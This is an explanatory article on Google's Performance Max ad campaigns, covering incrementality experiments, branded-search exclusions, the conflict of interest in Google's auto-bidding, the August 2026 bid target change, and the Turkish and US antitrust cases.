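Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) offers more direct evidence. Advertisers divided the United States into three comparable groups of regions, then ran Performance Max with branded terms in one group, without them in another and not at all in the third. The version without branded terms brought in more incremental revenue in only half of the experiments, but it brought in 24% more on average because its wins were larger than its losses.

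In every experiment that also measured new customers, the version without branded terms found them at a cost 19% to 60% lower. Haus concludes that branded terms steer spending towards existing customers. But the article doesn't give the number of tests, so one or two extreme results could account for much of the 24%. Haus sells such tests, and presents the mixed results as a reason for advertisers to run their own.

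One of its clients got the opposite result on revenue. Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test* describes a three-week experiment by Caraway, a kitchenware company that suspected that Google was crediting Performance Max with sales the company would have made anyway. The campaign with branded search terms brought in 1.95 times as much additional revenue as the one without them, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Google's reports overstated the results of the branded version by 33%, so about $100 of every $133 that Google credited to it was additional revenue.

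Caraway's result doesn't strictly contradict the finding that new customers cost less to acquire without branded terms, since the version that included them may have spent more. Haus does not report the spending for either version.

Haus suggests that excluding branded searches can hurt a campaign by leaving the software with less data. Companies whose average order was above $238, which tend to have fewer sales to learn from, got 27% more incremental revenue with branded terms included. The target may also matter. If the boot shop excluded branded searches but left its target at $40, the software could no longer buy the sales at $80. The shop would avoid paying for 90 sales it would have made anyway, but it would lose all 85 incremental ones. Haus does not say what targets Caraway used, so this is only a possible explanation.

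### Excluding the brand

In February 2023, Google announced brand exclusions, which keep Performance Max off searches for listed brands. Google's *About brand exclusions* says the setting also covers common misspellings and related subsidiary brands, which makes it more thorough than a list of negative keywords. It applies to Search and Shopping ads, though an advertiser can choose to keep showing Shopping ads on those searches.

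Google recommends the setting to advertisers who handle branded searches in a separate campaign and want to "avoid paying for clicks from users who are already navigating to your site". The boot shop can then give branded searches their own budget and target, so cheap branded sales no longer offset expensive ones elsewhere. If it still wanted the sales at $80, it would have to raise the Performance Max target, but it could then see what those sales cost.

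A brand exclusion doesn't measure whether the campaign creates new sales, however, because reported results will usually look worse once the cheapest conversions are gone, whether or not the shop has lost any sales. The exclusion also doesn't apply to YouTube and Display ads, which can get credit for sales to people who were going to buy anyway, such as a regular customer who watches ten seconds of the shop's video.

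### Google's uplift experiments

Frank's announcement also introduced uplift experiments, which test what happens when an advertiser adds Performance Max to its existing campaigns. Google splits the traffic, in half by default. According to Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max*, one half gets Performance Max and the advertiser's comparable Search, Video and Display campaigns, while the other gets only the comparable campaigns. Google chooses those campaigns unless the advertiser does, and the advertiser can change the list until the experiment ends. Settling the list at the start is safer, because changing it after seeing early results could bias the comparison.

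This design can account for sales that Performance Max takes from other campaigns. If Performance Max only takes 45 branded sales from a keyword campaign, the total is the same in both halves. But Google's *About Performance Max experiments* describes the result as an uplift in conversions, and Google Ads ordinarily reports conversions it has credited to an ad. If the uplift figure works the same way, sales that Performance Max takes from unpaid results can distort it.

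Suppose the boot shop has no keyword campaign on its name, and 45 people in each half of the traffic search for the shop and buy. In the half without Performance Max, they click the unpaid link, so no ad gets the credit. In the other half, they click the Performance Max ad. The experiment would show 45 extra conversions, although the shop sold the same number of boots in each half.

### Conversion Lift and regional tests

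Conversion Lift avoids this problem by withholding a campaign's ads from a random group of users. It then compares all conversions in that group with all conversions in a group that could be shown the ads, whether or not those users clicked. People who would have bought anyway appear in both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison. Google (2024) presented it as a way to find out whether "those customers [would] have converted anyway".

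Until October 2026, an advertiser needed a Google representative to set up a conversion lift study for Search or Performance Max. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Conversion Lift Measurement Now Self-Service*, reports that advertisers can now set one up themselves if they have at least 1,000 observed conversions and a campaign budget of $5,000. Google recommends 15 conversions a month for stable performance, and a campaign at that rate would take more than five years to reach 1,000.

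Even 1,000 conversions give only a rough answer. If the ads had no effect and two equal groups recorded about 500 sales each, chance would still produce a gap of up to about 60 sales in 19 studies out of 20. The study could easily miss a true gain of 10%, or about 50 sales. It also gives only one result for the whole campaign, so the boot shop could learn that half its reported sales were incremental, but not which ones. To measure what branded searches contributed, the shop would need to compare versions of the campaign with and without them, as Haus's clients did.

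Conversion Lift also depends on what Google can record. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Updates Conversion Lift Set Up Help Document*, reports that Conversion Lift studies can't use website conversions imported from Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website traffic. For offline sales, a record of the ad click is not enough, so advertisers should supply encoded customer details such as email addresses. This makes sense because people who never saw the ad have no click to record.

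A regional test can use the company's own sales figures instead. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that randomized tests comparing total sales give the right answer wherever a sale takes place, which matters to companies that also sell through other retailers. Haus found that, among brands that sold on Amazon, branded search ads raised sales on the brands' own sites by 3.1% on average, while their Amazon sales fell by 1.9%. A test that counted only purchases on the brand's own site would have missed the drop on Amazon.

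In September 2026 Google made Meridian GeoX, its free software for regional tests, generally available, and advertisers can use it with any advertising platform. The main drawback is that the advertiser has to stop or change its advertising in part of the country for several weeks. A small shop's regional sales may also vary too much for the test to detect the effect of the ads.

Because tests are costly, some companies run them occasionally and use the results to correct their daily reports. Caraway adjusts Google's figures this way, and TikTok does something similar on a larger scale for the ads it buys to attract new users. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares TikTok's ordinary reports with 18 rounds of experiments. In the eight comparisons with published figures, the reports overstated incremental users by 179% to 334%. After TikTok moved its spending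 based on the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues caution that seasons, product launches and market changes can make a correction out of date. A change of target can too. When the boot shop lowered its target from $40 to $24, the incremental share of its reported sales fell from 49% to 28%.

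## Can advertisers rely on an optimizer run by the company that sells the ads?

A shop too small to run a lift test or a regional experiment has to rely on Google's own figures, and Google has a financial interest in them. When the boot shop's ad appears above the results for "waterproof winter boots", Google sells the space, runs the auction, sets the shop's bid and then reports whether the ad led to a sale. The shop wants to pay as little as possible for each sale, while Google earns more when the shop pays more.

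### Where the interests diverge

How closely Google's interests match the advertiser's depends on whether the target cost per acquisition (CPA) or the budget limits the campaign. Suppose a shop has a target CPA of $10 and more budget than it needs. Google then earns about $10 for each conversion it records, so it can earn more only by finding more conversions. If the limit is instead a budget of $1,000 a month, Google earns $1,000 whether the shop makes 100 sales or 80. Its main reason to find the other 20 is that a disappointed advertiser may spend less next year. In both cases, Google immediately earns no more from a sale the ads caused than from one that would have happened anyway.

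Google still has a strong incentive to serve advertisers well. They can move their money to Meta or Amazon, and those whose sales grow tend to raise their budgets. Google also has information about each auction, such as who is searching and on what device, that no outside buyer can see in full. Suppose an independent bidding program would get the shop 80 sales for $1,000, while Google's software could get 110 but delivers only 100. The shop is better off with Google, even though it loses ten sales to the conflict of interest without ever knowing it.

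In 2020, the UK's competition regulator warned that platforms with market power might use "mechanisms such as automated bidding to extract more rent from advertisers", as quoted in Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2024), *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* Responding to a European Union case about its other advertising technology, Google said there was "nothing anticompetitive in providing services for ad buyers and sellers", in an update to Taylor (2023), *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology*.

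Google's conflict of interest gives it a motive and an opportunity to favor itself, but doesn't prove that it has done so. To prove that, advertisers would need evidence that the software bid more than their instructions called for, or passed over cheap sales to protect Google's revenue. They can't easily gather that evidence because they don't see the bids or the auctions they lost.

### Auto-bidding theory

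Researchers have studied parts of the problem with mathematical models. The results describe idealized markets, not Google's conduct, and some of the models assume that the company selling the ads has no conflict of interest with the advertiser.

One argument for Performance Max is that a single optimizer can move money between channels. Deng and colleagues, a team from Google and MIT, proved that separate budgets for each platform can match the single optimizer's result, while return targets alone may not. To see why, suppose the boot shop wants to pay $10 per sale on average. One platform offers 20 sales at $5 each, and a second offers 60 at $15 each. A single optimizer would buy all 20 sales at $5 and 20 of those at $15, for an average of $10.

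The shop can't get that result by setting only a target for each platform. If it allows the second platform $15 per sale, the software there buys all 60, and the overall average rises to $12.50. If it allows any less, the software buys none, and the shop ends up with 20 sales instead of 40. A $300 budget on the second platform solves the problem.

The shop could find the right budgets without seeing individual auctions. Deng and colleagues designed a method that adjusts budgets by trial and error, using only each platform's total spending and conversions. It learns slowly, since halving the error bound takes about eight times as many rounds. But in principle an advertiser can get the benefits of pooling without giving one seller control of the whole budget. Performance Max has only begun to offer channel caps, so its users can't yet do this fully within a campaign.

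The proof assumes that each platform gets as many conversions as possible within the limits the advertiser sets, so it doesn't show whether platforms actually do this. In simulations where platforms bid less well, the method's results worsened gradually. This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a seller deliberately favored itself.

The shop might also do better by understating its true target, for example by entering $8 per sale when it can afford $10. It is hard to work out whether this would help because each advertiser's software reacts to everyone else's bids, so the same set of targets can lead to several stable outcomes.

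*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) describes a strict test from earlier research by Alimohammadi and colleagues. An auction passes if an advertiser's worst outcome from stating its true target is at least as good as its best outcome from stating any other target. Both standard formats fail this test, the first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bid, and the second-price auction, in which they pay the runner-up's.

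Suppose an honest target of $10 could bring the shop 50 to 80 sales, and a target of $8 could bring 40 to 70. The strict test fails because the honest target's worst case, 50, is below the other target's best case, 70, even though the honest target is better in both the worst case and the best case. Liaw and Zhu, who work at Google, instead compare the two worst cases with each other and the two best cases with each other. They prove that the second-price auction passes both tests. For software that multiplies every predicted value by the same number, as the textbook bidding rule does, they prove this only for two advertisers.

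The theorem applies to advertisers who have no budget limit and want as many conversions as possible within their target, but the boot shop wants profit. In the earlier example, where it earned $12 on each pair of boots before advertising, it made more profit with a target of $7 than with $10. The theorem therefore gives it no reason to enter the highest average cost it could afford. The model also fixes the auction rules in advance, so it doesn't show whether a seller that knows advertisers' targets might change the rules to take advantage of them.

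Bergemann and colleagues studied how managed campaigns affect people who buy the advertised products. In a managed campaign, an advertiser sets a budget and broad goals and leaves the bidding to the platform. Performance Max fits that description. In their model, a single platform knows what each user would pay for each product. It can auction the ad space, or charge each seller a fixed fee and run the campaign itself, choosing which seller's ad a user sees and the price in the ad.

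Users in the model can also look up every seller's ordinary price, so no seller can charge more through an ad than it charges elsewhere. Under a managed campaign, sellers raise their ordinary prices so they can charge more through ads. The platform and the sellers together earn as much as if one company owned them all, but consumers do worse than they would under the auction. The boot shop sets its own prices in Performance Max, so this result doesn't apply directly. If a similar harm did occur, advertisers might have no reason to complain, since their customers would bear it.

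### The target change of August 2026

The advertiser's interests and Google's can differ, as with the bidding change that began on 17 August 2026, which moves budget-limited campaigns up towards their target cost.

An advertiser who enters a target CPA of $10 might mean "pay no more than $10, and less if possible" or "I'm happy to pay $10, so get me as many sales as you can at that price". With ample budget, both readings lead to the same result, because the software keeps buying more expensive sales until the average reaches $10. The results differ when the budget runs out before that point. *What Advertisers Need to Know About Google's Bid Target Changes* (Podmore, 2026) describes how advertisers had grown used to the first reading, but Google has moved to the second.

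The table uses the boot shop's market, where ten sales are available at $4 each, ten at $10 and ten at $16. It assumes that the software now hits the $10 target exactly, though Google promises only to get closer to it. The profit figures again count $12 of earnings on each pair.

| | Budget of $140 | Budget of $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Old behavior | 20 sales at $7 each, $100 profit | 30 sales at $10 each, $60 profit |
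| New behavior | 14 sales at $10 each, $28 profit | 30 sales at $10 each, $60 profit |

Under the old behavior, raising the budget by $160 brought 10 more sales at $16 each, and the shop could see its profit fall. The same increase now brings 16 more sales at what looks like $10 each, and profit more than doubles. The shop would still earn $40 less than it did on the smaller budget before the change, and pay Google $160 more, but it might conclude that it should have raised its budget long ago.

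The shop can avoid this by lowering its target to $7, which restores the 20 sales and the $100 profit. Google notified the advertisers it expected the change to affect. But its tool for resetting targets doesn't recommend a target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so some of the smallest advertisers have to work out their own.

Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* presents the change as a way to get "more predictable performance" as campaigns grow. This benefits an advertiser who plans to expand and has chosen the target carefully. Google also advises keeping the daily budget comfortably above average spending, which suits both that advertiser and Google.

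Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) predicted that advertisers would pay more because of the change. *Google Just Changed How It Spends Your Ad Budget* (2026), by the marketing agency 97th Floor, acknowledged that many advertisers were unhappy but argued that the change could benefit those whose targets reflect their real goals.

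The change is evidence of how much discretion Google has, because Google altered the effect of an instruction that advertisers had already given, and those who did nothing got the new behavior. It is poor evidence of deception, since Google was open about it.

### The Turkish investigation

The Turkish Competition Authority's board voted on 12 June 2025 to investigate whether Google had abused a dominant position through Performance Max (*A decision to open an investigation on the Economic Unity*, 2025). The Authority is concerned that Google uses Performance Max to extend its power in search advertising into other kinds of online advertising, exploits advertisers through a lack of transparency and control, and distorts competition by combining data from sources such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system.

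A shop that uses Performance Max for its search ads also buys YouTube and Display ads, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to Google's rivals. Google can answer that anyone who wants only search ads can still run keyword campaigns, but this answer is weaker for retailers whose Smart Shopping campaigns Google converted to Performance Max in 2022.

The Authority opened the case just as Google was beginning to extend channel and search terms reports to all campaigns, so the product has since become more transparent. The data concern is harder to resolve, because combining data may also be why Google's predictions are better than an outside buyer's. A remedy that separated the data could help rivals but leave the boot shop with fewer sales.

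The Authority found enough in its preliminary inquiry to justify an investigation, but that is not a finding that Google broke the law. The Reuters report, Erkoyun (2025), *Turkish competition authority launches probe into Google's PMAX*, included no response from Google. Digital Policy Alert's *Turkiye*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists no step in the case after it opened in June 2025, and the Authority does not appear to have announced a decision.

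Two other Turkish cases are easy to confuse with this one, but neither decides anything about Performance Max. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, reports that in November 2026 the Authority announced an investigation of Google's AI-written search answers. Rijo also mentions a fine of about 2.6 billion lira in December 2024 over software that websites use to manage their ads.

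### The US search ruling

In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and search text ads through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The case did not concern Performance Max, but the court also made findings about prices that bear on how far advertisers can trust Google.

According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court found that Google had used "pricing knobs" in its auctions to make search text ads more expensive. It raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed the increases but didn't realize Google was causing them. This is much stronger evidence than a conflict of interest, since it shows that Google exploited what advertisers couldn't see. But the evidence concerns the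 rules of the auction. The court did not find that Google's bidding software had worked against the advertisers who used it.

In the September 2025 remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) refused to make Google give advertisers more data on individual searches or restore a keyword option that would limit ads to searches matching the exact wording. Google's current "exact match" setting has also covered close variants of the keyword since 2014. Mehta held that the government had not shown that either measure would increase competition in search text ads.

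The government had never alleged that withholding the data was illegal, and it called no witness from the advertising industry, other than experts, to explain why advertisers still needed the keyword option. A Google executive testified that auto-bidding had largely removed the need for it, so the spread of automated buying became an argument against restoring a manual control. The court was deciding only how to remedy the violations it had found, so its refusals don't mean that advertisers have all the information they need.

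Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, to stop it from "increasing prices by secretly fine-tuning" them. Google makes thousands of changes a year, so the government and a committee of technical experts are to decide which count as material, focusing on those Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's prices by more than a set percentage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports that the judgment lasts six years and that Google planned to appeal the finding that it had broken the law.

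Performance Max buys search text ads, so its users also stand to benefit from these disclosures, but the order may not cover the software that bids for them. Google told advertisers that the August 2026 change "is specifically a bidding change" and that its auctions would stay the same. Google announced that change, but if the order covers only auction rules, Google could make a similar one without telling anyone. Such a change could still affect what the boot shop pays, because the price depends on the bids as well as the rules, and Google's software also sets many of the rival bids.
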